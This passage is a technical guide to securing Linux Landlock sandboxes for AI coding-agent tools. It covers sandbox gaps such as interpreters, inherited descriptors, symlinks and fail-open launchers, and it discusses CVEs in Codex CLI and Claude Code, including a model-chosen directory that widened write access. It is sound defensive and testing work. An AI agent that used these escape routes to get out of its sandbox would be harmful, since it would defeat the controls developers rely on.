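Blocking writes doesn't stop a malicious configuration that arrives with the repository, as it could in CVE-2025-61260. The agent program also has to get the developer's approval before it loads settings from a project the developer hasn't used before.

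### Permission to run an interpreter

| Rules as written | What the author expected | What the kernel allows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `EXEC` on Python, and only `READ` on `project/scripts` | The tool can't run the scripts | Python can read the scripts and carry out their instructions | Limit the files, sockets and system calls that Python may use |
| `EXEC` on Python and the dynamic loader, and `READ` on `/usr` | Python is the only program that can run | The loader can load other compiled programs in `/usr` | `READ` only on the libraries that Python needs |

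The missing `EXEC` only stops the tests from starting a script directly. Python needs only read permission on the script to run it, and can also run code that was never in a file. Shells, Node.js and most other interpreters work the same way.

Similarly, a process that can execute the dynamic loader and read a compiled program can often run that program. In the earlier two-layer example, the kernel refused to start the compiler directly, but the profile allowed reading all of `/usr`. That refusal would prevent accidental use of the compiler but wouldn't reliably stop hostile code from running it through the loader.

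Code run through an interpreter or loader still stays in the same Landlock domain, so a script can't open an SSH key if Python can't. It is a mistake to give an interpreter wide file access and rely on the absence of `EXEC` to keep unwanted code from using that access.

### Descriptors and local services

A tool can sometimes use a resource without opening a protected file or making a new network connection.

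| Rules as written | What the author expected | What the kernel allows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for the host program's session history, which is already open | The tool can't read earlier conversations | Reading the history through an inherited descriptor | Close every descriptor the tool doesn't need |
| All network rights handled and no port rules | The tool can't send data anywhere | Sending data on a connection that the host program left open | The same |
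| No rule for `/run` on a kernel without ABI 9 | The tool can't reach services with sockets there | Connecting to any socket file the user may use | A newer kernel with `RESOLVE_UNIX` handled, or a mount namespace without the sockets |
| `RESOLVE_UNIX` on `/run` | The tests can use the local PostgreSQL database | Connecting to every other service with a socket under `/run` | `RESOLVE_UNIX` on `/run/postgresql` |

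Landlock rules can't restrict a descriptor that a tool inherits, whether it refers to a file or a socket. According to Salaün, the abstract-socket scope doesn't stop a tool from sending on a socket that was already connected, and a tool doesn't need the right to bind a port if its UDP socket already has a local one.

The launcher should therefore mark all descriptors above standard error for closing just before it starts the tool:

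```c
must(close_range(3, ~0U, CLOSE_RANGE_CLOEXEC));
```

The launcher can mark open descriptors close-on-exec by calling `close_range` with the `CLOSE_RANGE_CLOEXEC` flag. Linux has supported this flag since version 5.11, so every kernel with Landlock has it. If the tool needs a particular descriptor, the launcher can clear the mark on that one afterwards. Having each part of the host program mark its own descriptors is more fragile, because a single library that fails to do so can expose a file or connection. The leak may also be intermittent, since it depends on what the host program has open when the tool starts.

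Local services are a problem because Landlock restricts the tool but not the programs that act on its requests. The session bus, which programs on a Linux desktop use to send each other requests, can be as dangerous as the container daemon and the SSH agent described earlier. On many desktops, the user's service manager accepts requests over the bus to start programs. These programs are children of the service manager, so they don't inherit the tool's restrictions. Password stores often use the bus too.

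Removing the environment variables that hold these services' addresses prevents accidental use but doesn't stop hostile code, because most of the sockets have well-known paths. The bus and the display server may also use abstract sockets, so the ruleset should enable the abstract-socket scope as well as handle `RESOLVE_UNIX`.

A rule for a single socket file stops working when the service restarts and creates a new file. For PostgreSQL, a rule for the directory that holds only its sockets avoids this. A service that puts its socket directly in `/run` may need a proxy socket in its own directory.

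### From policy text to rules

Developers usually write profiles as text, but a Landlock rule needs an open file or directory. Errors can occur when the launcher opens the paths listed in a profile, even if the text looks correct.

| Policy text | What the author expected | What the kernel allows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `WRITE` on `project/output`, a symbolic link to `/home/dev` | The tool can write to a subdirectory | Writing throughout the home directory | Refuse links when opening paths in the project |
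| `WRITE` on `.` | The tool can write to the project | Writing to whatever directory the launcher is in | Start from a descriptor for the project directory |
| `WRITE` on `$BUILD_ROOT/`, with the variable empty | The tool can write to the build directory | Writing to every file the user may change, because the path is `/` | Stop if a variable is missing or empty |
| `WRITE` on `project`, with protection for a settings file that doesn't exist yet | The tool can't change the settings | Creating the file with any contents | Put a read-only placeholder there before the tool starts |

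When the launcher opens a path for a rule, the kernel follows symbolic links by default, so the rule attaches to the link's target. A tool that can create links in the project may therefore influence the profile of the next tool call. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) describes a related flaw in Codex CLI. In workspace-write mode, Codex followed links out of the permitted directory, so a malicious repository could cause it to overwrite files elsewhere and possibly run code. Version 0.12.0 fixed this. The entry doesn't identify which part of Codex followed the links, so the mistake may not have been in its Landlock rules.

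A launcher can ask the kernel to reject links while it opens a path:

```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS,
};
int fd = must(syscall(SYS_openat2, project_fd, "output",
                      &how, sizeof(how)));
```

`project_fd` is a descriptor for the project directory, which the launcher opens when the session starts. The call fails if any part of the path is a symbolic link or if the path leaves the project. The launcher then passes `fd` to `landlock_add_rule`, so nobody can replace the directory between the check and the rule. A launcher that checks the text of a path and opens it later leaves time for such a replacement.

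Some system paths are legitimate symbolic links. For example, `/etc/resolv.conf` often points to a file in `/run`. The launcher can follow these links as long as they come from a fixed list and the tool can't change them.

The relative path `.` refers to the launcher's current working directory. If the developer starts the agent from the home directory and then selects a project, `.` may still refer to the home directory. The code above also fixes this, because `openat2` resolves a relative path from `project_fd`.

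An empty variable can be more harmful than a misspelt path, which normally fails to open. If `$BUILD_ROOT` is empty, `$BUILD_ROOT/` becomes `/`, which always opens, and the tool runs without errors because it can write everywhere it needs to. The launcher can reject empty variables and refuse any write rule for `/`, `/home` or the developer's home directory itself.

If a path that the tool needs doesn't exist, the launcher can stop, omit the rule, or grant access to the parent directory. Omitting the rule may break the tool but doesn't expose anything. Granting access to the parent usually makes the tool work, but it also grants access to everything else in that directory.

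A missing path is more dangerous when the sandbox is supposed to protect it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the bubblewrap sandbox of the coding agent Claude Code protected `.claude/settings.local.json`, but didn't protect `.claude/settings.json` if that file was missing at start-up. The directory was writable, so code in the sandbox could create the file and add hooks, which would run with the user's full permissions after a restart. The flaw affected Claude Code versions before 2.1.2, according to the *CVE-2026-25725* entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

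That case didn't involve Landlock, but a Landlock launcher can make the same mistake if it grants `CREATE` on the settings file's parent directory. Creating an empty settings file in advance isn't enough protection, because a rule that grants `WRITE` on the parent directory also lets the tool edit that file. The launcher has to mount the empty file read-only or withhold `WRITE` from the whole directory.

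### CVE-2025-59532: a boundary chosen by the model

A tool call often specifies a command and the working directory to run it in. Codex CLI used this directory for a second purpose, which caused the best-documented error of this kind.

| Rule as written | What the author expected | What the kernel allows | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `WRITE` on the tool call's working directory | The directory is in the user's project | Writing in any directory the model names, if the user may write there | `WRITE` on the directory where the user started the session |

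OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025) reproduces the official advisory, which GitHub published on 19 September 2025. Codex could treat a working directory generated by the model as the sandbox's writable root, even if that directory was outside the folder where the user started the session. This allowed writing files and running commands wherever the Codex process had permission. Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the problem.

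The flaw affected Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025). The entry rates its severity as high (8.6 out of 10) and classifies the cause as improper input validation.

The flaw didn't affect the sandbox's network restriction, so a command still couldn't upload data directly if network access was off. It also didn't give Codex more permissions than the user who started it. But write access to the home directory includes files such as `~/.zshrc`, which run outside the sandbox, so the network restriction might only have delayed an upload.

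OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex CLI 0.39.0 and in version 0.4.12 of its editor extension. Codex now derives the boundary from where the user started the session. It also canonicalises the path, resolving links and parts such as `..` to find the actual location.

At the time, Codex used Landlock for its file rules on Linux, and Landlock enforced them as written. Bubblewrap would also have made the wrong directory writable, given the same rules. Even a model that wasn't hostile could have named the wrong directory, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

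A session layer that allowed writing only in the project would have contained the mistake. A launcher should also treat every field of a tool call as untrusted input. It can start the command in the requested working directory after checking that the directory is inside the project, but it should choose the profile from a fixed list and take the profile's paths from the user's settings.

### How much each error exposes

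The errors below are ranked from most to least serious, based on a judgement of their effect on a typical developer's machine. The order may differ for a particular profile. For example, an inherited descriptor is harmless if it refers to a public file, but could expose the whole machine if it refers to the container daemon's socket. Ordinary use reveals few of these errors because people rarely notice access that a tool has but never tries to use.

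| Error | What it exposes | Would ordinary use reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a container daemon or desktop bus | Possibly the whole machine or the user's whole account | No |
| Boundary taken from the model's input | Every file the user may change | Only if the model names a wrong directory and somebody notices |
| Empty variable, relative path or symbolic link in a write rule | Anything from one unintended directory to every file the user may change | Rarely, because the tool usually still works |
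| Write access to hooks, start-up files or agent settings, including missing ones | Commands that run later with the user's full permissions | No |
| Read, write or network rights left out of the handled set | Every resource of that kind that the user can reach | No |
| Inherited descriptor | The open file or connection | No, and it may not happen on every run |
| Access to an SSH agent | Servers and repositories that accept the developer's keys | No |
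| Read access to a parent directory with secrets | Credentials and private files, especially if the tool can send data out | Sometimes, if a secret appears in the tool's output |
| Shared temporary directory | Other programs' temporary files, and data passed between tools | Occasionally, when two programs choose the same file name |
| `TRUNCATE` left out of the handled set | The contents of files the user may write to, which a tool could erase | Only after data loss |
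| `EXEC` on an interpreter or the dynamic loader | Programs the author meant to block, within the profile's other limits | No |
| `WRITE_FILE` granted without `TRUNCATE` | Existing contents of the files the rule covers | Often, because many programs fail when they try to replace a file |

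## When the tool runs without its sandbox

Even if every rule in a profile is correct, the tool has the developer's full access until the launcher's system calls succeed. If one fails and the launcher starts the tool anyway, the launcher has failed open. This is hard to notice because the tool works normally, perhaps more reliably than before, since nothing blocks it.

### Errors during start-up

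The launcher gets the Landlock version from the kernel, creates a ruleset, adds rules and applies them. The error codes below come from Salaün, except in the row on container filters.

| Call | Cause of the failure | Error code | If the launcher starts the tool anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version query | The kernel's build doesn't include Landlock | `ENOSYS` | No Landlock restrictions |
| Version query | Landlock isn't in the list of security modules to start at boot | `EOPNOTSUPP` | The same |
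| Version query | A container's seccomp filter refuses the call | Usually `EPERM` or `ENOSYS` | The same |
| `landlock_create_ruleset` | The ruleset contains something newer than the kernel | `EINVAL` or `E2BIG` | The same |
| `landlock_restrict_self` | The process hasn't set no_new_privs | `EPERM` | No new layer |
| `landlock_restrict_self` | The launcher passes a flag newer than the kernel | `EINVAL` | No new layer |
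| `landlock_restrict_self` | The thread already has 16 layers | `E2BIG` | The earlier layers apply, but the tool's own profile doesn't |

A failed `landlock_add_rule` is less dangerous because it leaves the tool with too little access. Salaün says a launcher can safely ignore one such failure, `EAFNOSUPPORT`, which means the kernel has no TCP/IP support and so no TCP or UDP to restrict.

The `lsm=` boot parameter replaces the kernel's default list of security modules. If an administrator sets it to enable another module but leaves out `landlock`, every Landlock sandbox on the machine stops working at the next reboot, even if it worked when tested. Containers use the host's kernel, so only a change on the host can fix this.

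A container's system-call filter can block Landlock on a kernel that supports it. For example, an allowlist written before Linux 5.13 wouldn't include Landlock's system calls. If the filter returns `ENOSYS`, the launcher can't distinguish the blocked call from a kernel without Landlock, and the developer may upgrade the kernel without fixing the problem.

A launcher that checks only its last Landlock call can run the tool without any new restrictions. `landlock_create_ruleset` returns -1 when it fails, and `landlock_restrict_self` accepts -1 in place of a ruleset if the only flag is the one that mutes logs from nested sandboxes. If the launcher passes only that flag and ignores the first error, the last call succeeds but changes the logging without creating a domain.

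When a process sets no_new_privs with a separate `prctl` call, it can end up with no_new_privs but no Landlock layer, so a monitoring program can't use no_new_privs as evidence that the sandbox is active. The no_new_privs flag in ABI 11 prevents this mismatch because it requires a ruleset and sets no_new_privs only if the kernel enforces that ruleset.

### Threads that keep their access

Kernels with a Landlock ABI below 8 can't apply a ruleset to threads that are already running. On these kernels, Salaün's sample code drops `TSYNC`, the flag for doing this, with a warning that the result is the same as with the flag only if the process is single-threaded.

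If a host program with a dozen threads applies its session profile only from the main thread, the other eleven keep the developer's full access, even though every Landlock call succeeds. Hostile code in the restricted thread could also interfere with the others, because all threads in a process share memory. Salaün says threads are not security boundaries.

Before it applies a profile, the launcher can count the process's threads by listing `/proc/self/task`. If there is more than one thread and the kernel lacks `TSYNC`, the launcher should stop. The developer can then use the small single-threaded starter program described earlier.

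According to Salaün, `TSYNC` overrides the Landlock configuration of the other threads, whatever domains they had before. A thread that had already added a narrower layer could therefore lose it, so the host program should apply its session profile before any thread adds its own layer.

### Best effort or a minimum version

Salaün recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program enforces whatever restrictions the kernel supports. If the version query fails, his sample code prints a message and returns 0, the usual value for success. If the query shows that Landlock is available but the code can't create or enforce the ruleset, it returns 1, for failure.

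Wang and Zheng instead make Sandlock require ABI 6 and refuse to run on anything older, so that it never silently falls back to a weaker policy. ABI 6 is the first version with all the Landlock features that Sandlock uses: file rules, TCP ports, and limits on signals and abstract sockets. A `check` command reports which features a machine supports. The ABI 6 requirement excludes some machines still in use, such as those running Ubuntu 24.04 with its original kernel, which has ABI 4.

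Best effort suits a program that hardens itself. The developer of an image viewer, for example, trusts the viewer's code and uses Landlock to limit the damage if a malformed picture exploits a bug. People would use the viewer even without Landlock, so partial protection is better than none. If the viewer refused to start on an older kernel, they would probably switch to another viewer, which might have no sandbox.

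An agent's launcher should not start the tool if a required restriction is missing. The developer lets the agent run commands unattended because the profile keeps those commands away from private files and the network. Without the profile, untrusted code would have access that the developer never agreed to.

The main objection is that a launcher that refuses too often may lead developers to turn off the sandbox completely, which is worse than a sandbox with one gap. This risk is real, especially on servers where developers can't upgrade the kernel. But the launcher can offer alternatives, such as approving each command, running the tool in a virtual machine, or a user setting that accepts a specific gap. A person should make that choice, and the launcher shouldn't let the model make it through a tool call.

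A minimum ABI version is also only a rough substitute for a list of required features. Some profiles need to restrict connections to pathname UNIX sockets, which ABI 6 can't do. Conversely, a launcher that blocks internet sockets with seccomp doesn't need Landlock's TCP rights.

### One profile on three kernels

Suppose a best-effort launcher uses the test-runner profile from earlier on three machines. Salaün's latest sample ruleset has 25 restrictions: 17 file rights, four network rights, two scopes, and two permissions for capabilities and namespaces. The compatibility code keeps 23 of them on the machine with ABI 10, 20 on the one with ABI 6 and 15 on the one with ABI 3, and every Landlock call succeeds on all three.

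Each row below adds to the losses in the rows above it.

| Kernel | What Landlock no longer guarantees | Does another part of the profile cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| ABI 10 (Linux 7.2) | The tests can't create namespaces or use capabilities inside them | Yes, the system-call policy refuses new namespaces |
| ABI 6 (Linux 6.12) | The tests can't send data over UDP | Yes, the seccomp filter allows only UNIX sockets |
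| | The tests can't connect to the developer's services through socket files | No |
| | The audit log can record what Landlock blocked | No |
| | One call can apply a session profile to every thread | Only if the launcher applies it while single-threaded |
| ABI 3 (Linux 6.2 to 6.6) | The tests can't connect to servers over TCP | Yes, the same seccomp filter |
| | The tests can't stop the developer's other programs | No |
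| | The tests can't connect to the developer's services through abstract sockets | No |
| | The tests can't send commands to devices | Mostly, because `/dev/null` is the only device they may open |

The SSH key file stays unreadable on all three kernels, but on ABI 6 and ABI 3 the tests can reach the SSH agent. They can't use its signatures over the internet because they have no connection, but they may still do harm through other local services. On ABI 3, the tests can also kill the developer's editor.

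### GitLab's agent sandbox

GitLab's agent platform runs tasks ("flows") as jobs on a machine called a runner. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT) lets each flow connect only to approved domains and write only to the working directory and `/tmp`, and blocks it from reading `~/.ssh`. SRT uses bubblewrap on Linux, so it can fail to start for different reasons than a Landlock sandbox, but the launcher must still either refuse to run the flow or run it without the sandbox.

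The sandbox applies only if three conditions are true:

- The job's Docker image contains SRT. GitLab's default image has included it since version 0.0.6, while a custom image needs SRT 0.0.20 or later.
- The session runs on a runner.
- The job can create the user and mount namespaces that SRT needs.

SRT also needs bubblewrap, `socat` and `ripgrep`, so a custom image with SRT but without these programs can't create the sandbox either.

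By default, the flow runs even if GitLab can't apply the sandbox. If SRT is present but can't create the namespaces, the job log contains this warning:

```
Warning: SRT found but can't create sandbox (insufficient privileges), running command directly without sandbox
```

The project's network policy and the administrator's network controls then have no effect, so the flow can connect to anything the runner can reach. GitLab acknowledges that a flow can run fine and still be unprotected. The warning links to guidance on configuring the runner, but it's easy to miss because few people read the log of a job that succeeded.

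GitLab 19.6 added a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes the job fail instead of continuing without protection. The owner of a top-level group can turn it on for all the group's projects and subgroups, and an administrator can turn it on for a whole GitLab installation. Projects can't turn it off in their configuration files. The sandbox had been generally available since version 18.8, several releases before this setting was added.

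GitLab acknowledges that the setting can't guarantee isolation in a project that uses a custom image or a set-up script. GitLab checks whether the job has a command called `srt`, but such a project controls which program has that name. The setting does protect against an ordinary installation or permission problem, which is probably the more common cause of an unprotected run.

For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends restricting outgoing traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or a network policy in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. These restrictions are worth adding even with the new setting on, because they are outside the job and the project can't remove them.

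### Codex's early fallbacks

On 28 April 2025, Codex's developers made it refuse to run when its sandbox failed, unless it was in a container that somebody had explicitly marked as safe. They later added a fallback that kept part of the sandbox.

OpenAI (2025) describes tests of the Landlock sandbox three days later. On Ubuntu 24.04.1, Codex created a file inside the sandbox without asking for approval. In a Linux container on a Mac, the sandbox didn't work. The commit notes don't give the cause, but Docker on a Mac runs containers in a Linux virtual machine, whose kernel may have lacked Landlock, or the container's filter may have blocked it. In response, the developer made Codex stop with a detailed error message.

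By January 2026, Codex was also using read-only mounts to protect `.git` and `.codex` inside the writable project. These mounts need a user namespace, and the whole sandbox failed to start on machines that don't allow one. On 14 January, OpenAI changed Codex to skip the mounts if the kernel denied permission to create the namespaces, and to apply the Landlock rules anyway.

This fallback still restricted writes outside the project but left `.git`, including its hooks, writable. The mount setup function returned success anyway, and the commit description doesn't mention a warning to the user. The project's README still described `.git` as protected.

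The Landlock fallback was better than no sandbox, but it lacked a protection that Codex's documentation led users to expect. Codex could have kept that protection by making the whole project read-only on these machines, or by asking the user to approve each command that needed to write to the project. Two months later, OpenAI made Codex reject policies that the fallback couldn't enforce.

The January change also made Codex set `no_new_privs` before it installs the seccomp filter or the Landlock rules, because otherwise the kernel can reject them with `EPERM`. The same error can also mean that the machine doesn't allow user namespaces. A launcher therefore needs to check which call failed before it uses a fallback, and it should always stop if `landlock_restrict_self` returns `EPERM`.

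### Tools started by another route

A sandbox can start correctly and still not cover some of the code an agent runs. In the May 2025 version of Codex, only the `--full-auto` and `--auto-edit` options turned the sandbox on. With `--dangerously-auto-approve-everything`, commands ran without a sandbox or a request for approval.

GitLab also lets a project define a set-up script that runs before a flow starts, and GitLab's *security considerations* explains that this script runs outside SRT. The script has access to the tokens of the user who triggered the flow, so anyone who can change it can run code with another user's credentials. GitLab reads the configuration file only from the project's default branch, so a change takes effect only after somebody merges it. Reviewers should treat the script as unsandboxed code, even if the new setting requires a sandbox for the flow itself.

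Hooks and local tool servers also run without the sandbox if the host program starts them directly and uses the launcher only for shell commands. A developer can find these cases by searching the host program's code for every place it starts a process.

Wang and Zheng describe two ways to add Sandlock to an existing agent. The host program can put each command in its own sandbox, or it can apply Landlock to itself after it has started. A tool server can use the first method to give every tool call a separate profile. The second method also restricts any hook or tool server that the host program starts afterwards, including those the developer overlooked. For this to work, every thread that can start one must have the restrictions.

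Self-restriction must leave the host program enough access to do its own work, so it can't replace the narrower profiles. It also doesn't cover any tool server that was already running or that another program started. A server started by the desktop's service manager, for example, needs its own launcher or a restriction in the service manager's settings. Sandlock's supervisor needs a separate parent process, so a program that restricts itself gets only the fixed Landlock rules.

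### A start-up rule for launchers

A launcher should start a tool only after confirming every protection the profile requires. The C sketch below does this for the test runner. `socket_filter` is true if the profile's seccomp filter allows only UNIX sockets, and `hidden_sockets` is true if a mount namespace hides the developer's socket files. `refuse` reports the problem to the developer and exits without starting the tool.

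```c
struct need { const char *what; int abi; int covered; };
struct need needs[] = {
    { "file access and truncation",    3, 0 },
    { "TCP connections",               4, socket_filter },
    { "signals and abstract sockets",  6, 0 },
    { "services behind socket files",  9, hidden_sockets },
    { "UDP",                          10, socket_filter },
    { 0 }
};

int abi = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
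                                  LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION);
if (abi < 0)
    refuse("Landlock is unavailable", errno);

for (struct need *n = needs; n->what; n++)
    if (abi < n->abi && !n->covered)
        refuse(n->what, 0);
```

On ABI 6, this launcher runs the tests only if a mount namespace hides the socket files. On ABI 3, it never runs them, because nothing else in the profile restricts signals or abstract sockets. A formatter's profile could have a shorter list if its seccomp filter blocked all sockets and signals.

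These checks show only that the kernel supports the features and that the profile includes the alternatives. The launcher still has to apply them:

1. Create a single-threaded child process.
2. Set up any mounts, then no_new_privs, Landlock and the seccomp filter, and stop if any call fails.
3. Send the parent a record of what the child applied, through a pipe that closes when the tool starts.
4. Start the tool.

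If the record doesn't arrive, the parent treats the start as failed and stops the child. The tool can't forge the record because the pipe closes before any of the tool's code runs.

The record should list the restrictions that the launcher passed to the kernel, because the profile's text is the same whether or not the compatibility code removed any. For a run on ABI 6, it might look like this:

```
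profile=test-runner abi=6 threads=1
landlock: files=16/17 network=2/4 scopes=2/2 permissions=0/2
seccomp: installed, UNIX sockets only, new namespaces refused
not in Landlock: UDP (seccomp), namespaces (seccomp),
                 socket files (mount namespace)
```

The launcher should keep these records where the tools can't change them. If a server's kernel turns out to be older than its administrator thought, the developer can use the records to identify which runs lacked a restriction and which credentials to replace.

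## Testing that a profile blocks what it should

Ordinary use rarely reveals an unnecessary permission, so a developer could run `pytest` for years without learning that it can read the SSH key. A test for such permissions has to attempt the actions that the profile is supposed to block.

### Pairs of cases around each rule

A boundary test checks that an access just inside a rule succeeds and a similar access just outside it fails. For the rule that lets the test runner read `/home/dev/project`, the test can try to read `src/app.py` in that directory and then a file in `/home/dev/project-old`. The directory names are similar because a launcher that compared paths as plain text might mistake `project-old` for part of `project`.

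The program that prepares the cases and judges the results (the harness) should use the real launcher. It puts the cases in an ordinary test file in a copy of the project and asks the launcher to run `pytest` with its usual profile:

```python
def attempt(action):
    try:
        action()
        return "ok"
    except OSError as e:
        return errno.errorcode[e.errno]

def test_project_boundary():
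    inside  = lambda: open("/home/dev/project/src/app.py").close()
    outside = lambda: open("/home/dev/project-old/marker").close()
    assert attempt(inside)  == "ok"
    assert attempt(outside) == "EACCES"
```

Most test cases should run in a second Python process that `pytest` starts, because hostile code may also start child processes. The check for inherited file descriptors should run in `pytest` itself. Python's `subprocess` module closes most descriptors when it starts a child, so a check in the child would pass even if the launcher had leaked an open file to `pytest`.

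A separate compiled test program can't test this profile, because the profile doesn't let it start. A harness that counted every failure as a refusal would then report that the profile blocks everything. Test cases for access the profile should allow would expose this mistake, because they would fail too.

### Marker files and a control run

A marker file stands in for a secret and contains a random string that occurs nowhere else. After the run, the harness searches the tool's output, the report and the scratch directory for the string. This search can reveal a leak that no individual test case covers, such as a plugin that copies a settings file into the report.

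Like the recordings, the suite should run in a disposable virtual machine, with markers at the usual paths for keys and tokens. It first runs every case without the launcher, and even the forbidden actions should succeed. If a marker is unreadable without the sandbox, perhaps because it belongs to the wrong user, a refusal inside the sandbox doesn't show that the profile works. Salaün uses `/etc/passwd` as an example of a Landlock denial for the same reason. Every user can normally read that file, so the refusal must come from Landlock.

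The control run really does overwrite and delete files, so the harness has to restore the project afterwards.

### Requiring the right error

Each outside case should require a particular error code, because an attempt can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the profile.

| Result | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| `EACCES` | Landlock refused a file, a socket file or a port, or ordinary user permissions refused the file |
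| `EPERM` | Landlock refused a signal, an abstract socket or a capability, or the seccomp filter refused the call |
| `EXDEV` | Landlock refused a move or link between directories, or the directories are on different filesystems |
| `EBADF` | The descriptor isn't open |
| `ENOENT` | The file doesn't exist, or a mount namespace hides it |
| `ECONNREFUSED` | The sandbox allowed the connection attempt, but nothing was listening |

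`ECONNREFUSED` is the easiest to misread. It looks like a blocked connection, but the tool would have connected if a server had been running.

`EXDEV` can be misleading on Debian 13 because `/tmp` is normally a separate filesystem in memory, so a hard link from the project to the scratch directory fails even without a sandbox. The control run would reveal this, and the suite below avoids the problem by linking between two directories in `/tmp`.

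Testing a profile requires attempting the operations it should block, because system calls that report permissions can miss Landlock's restrictions. `access` does not check Landlock's rules, as described earlier. On kernels with ABI 12, `capget` also lists capabilities that the ruleset denies, so Salaün advises against using it to find out what the policy permits.

### The suite for the Python test runner

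The finished test-runner profile has 11 file rules. The first group of test cases checks the boundary of each rule, and every case outside a boundary must fail with `EACCES`.

| Rule | Must succeed | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/dev/project` | Read `src/app.py` | Read a marker in `/home/dev/project-old` |
| `/usr/bin/python3.13` | Start a second Python | Start `/usr/bin/git` |
| The dynamic loader | Start it directly | Start `libc.so.6`, an executable library in the same directory |
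| `/usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu` | Read `libc.so.6` | Read `/usr/lib/os-release` |
| `/usr/lib/python3.13` | Read `os.py` | List `/usr/lib/python3` |
| `/etc/python3.13` | Read `sitecustomize.py` | Read `/etc/passwd` |
| `/etc/ld.so.cache` | Read it | Read `/etc/ld.so.conf` |
| `/usr/share/zoneinfo` | Read `Europe/Paris` | Read a licence in `/usr/share/common-licenses` |
| `/sys/devices/system/cpu/online` | Read it | Read `possible` in the same directory |
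| `/dev/null` | Write to it | Read `/dev/zero` |
| `/tmp/pytest-run` | Create a file | Create a file directly in `/tmp` |

The second group checks which rights the rules grant, because a rule can cover the correct directory and still let the tool do too much there.

| Right | Must succeed in the scratch directory | Must fail | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Change a file | Change `project/src/app.py` | `EACCES` |
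| Truncate | Empty a file | Empty `project/src/app.py` after opening it read-only | `EACCES` |
| Create | Create a directory | Create a file in `project/tests` | `EACCES` |
| Delete | Delete a file | Delete a file in `project/tests` | `EACCES` |
| Symbolic links | Create an ordinary file | Create a symbolic link in the scratch directory | `EACCES` |
| Move or link | Move a file between subdirectories | Hard-link a marker from another directory in `/tmp` | `EXDEV` |

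The third group covers everything else. Before the launcher runs, the harness opens a marker file as descriptor 50 and puts another marker in an environment variable. It also starts a sleeping process and two servers, one listening on a socket file and the other on an abstract socket.

| Resource | Must succeed | Must fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet sockets | Create a UNIX socket | Create a TCP socket; create a UDP socket | `EPERM` |
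| Abstract sockets | Connect to a server that the test started | Connect to the harness's server | `EPERM` |
| Socket files | Send data through a connected pair of sockets | Connect to the harness's server | `EACCES` |
| Signals | Stop a child process | Stop the harness's sleeping process | `EPERM` |
| Namespaces | Create an ordinary child process | Create a user namespace | `EPERM` |
| System calls | No separate case | Call `ptrace`, `io_uring_setup` and `process_vm_readv` | `EPERM` |
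| Descriptors | Write to standard output | Read from descriptor 50 | `EBADF` |
| Environment | Find the scratch home directory in `HOME` | Find the harness's variable | Not set |

Five marker files stand in for secrets: an SSH key, a cloud credentials file, `.netrc`, a saved token in `.config` and a `.env` file in another repository. The tool must get `EACCES` when it tries to open each one.

The first group has 22 cases, the second 12, the third 18 and the last five, 57 in total. Of these, 24 must succeed and 33 must fail. Running all 57 on three supported kernels gives 171 results, and a fourth kernel that is too old adds one more. Containers share the host's kernel, so each kernel version needs its own virtual machine.

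| Kernel | What changes in the suite |
|---|---|
| Linux 6.6 (ABI 3) | A single case: the launcher must refuse to start `pytest` |
| Linux 6.12 (ABI 6) | A mount namespace hides the harness's socket file, so the error is `ENOENT` |
| Linux 7.0 (ABI 8) | The same, but the audit log can confirm Landlock's refusals |
| Linux 7.3 (ABI 11) | Landlock refuses the socket file with `EACCES`, and trace events are available |

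The harness has to accept `ENOENT` for the hidden socket on the two middle kernels. The control run shows that the socket exists, so the error is still good evidence that the profile blocks access to it.

### Mutation testing

A suite of 57 cases may still have gaps. Programmers use mutation testing to find them: a tool makes a small change to a program, such as reversing a comparison, and checks whether any test fails. The same method works for profiles. A script changes one rule or setting at a time, runs the suite and records whether some case gives the wrong result:

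```
mutation score = changes detected / (changes made − changes with no effect)
```

A change has no effect if, for example, it adds `READ` on `project/src`, which the rule on `project` already grants.

These ten changes all give the test runner more access:

| Change to the profile | Detected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move `READ` from `project` up to `/home/dev` | Yes | The tool can read several markers |
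| Move the scratch rule up to `/tmp` | Yes | The tool can create a file there |
| Move Python's rule up to `/usr/bin` | Yes | Git starts |
| Add `EDIT` on `project` | Yes | The tool can change `src/app.py` |
| Stop handling `TRUNCATE` | Yes | The tool can empty `src/app.py` |
| Remove the signal scope | Yes | The harness's process stops |
| Leave inherited descriptors open | Yes | The tool can read from descriptor 50 |
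| Add `READ` on `/home/dev/.cache` | No | There is no marker in that directory |
| Stop handling `IOCTL_DEV` | No | No case sends a device command |
| Stop handling `CONNECT_TCP` | No | The seccomp filter refuses to create the socket first |

The score is 7 out of 10. Two of the gaps need new cases. One adds a marker in `.cache`. The other sends a terminal command to `/dev/null`, which Landlock should refuse with `EACCES`. If the ruleset no longer handled `IOCTL_DEV`, the error would be `ENOTTY`, meaning that the device isn't a terminal. These two cases bring the suite to 59.

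The missing TCP right doesn't expose anything yet, because the seccomp filter also blocks those connections. But if somebody later relaxed the filter so that tests could start a local web server, the tests could also connect to any host. The harness can find the fault by running the network cases again without the filter. A session profile can hide mistakes in a tool's profile in the same way, so the harness should also test the tool's profile on its own.

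A high score is meaningless if most of the changes remove access. The suite detects the deletion of any one of the 11 file rules, so adding these 11 changes would raise the score from 70% to 86% (18 of 21) without improving the tests. Ordinary use would probably reveal most of the deletions anyway, so it is better to report a separate score for changes that widen access.

A fuller set might move each of the 11 file rules up one level, delete each one, and stop handling each of the 23 Landlock restrictions available on Linux 7.3. When the script removes a handled right, it must also remove that right from the rules, or the kernel will reject them. Running all 59 cases against each of these 45 changes produces 2,655 results. One kernel is enough for most of them, because the aim is to test the suite.

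### Checking refusals in the audit log

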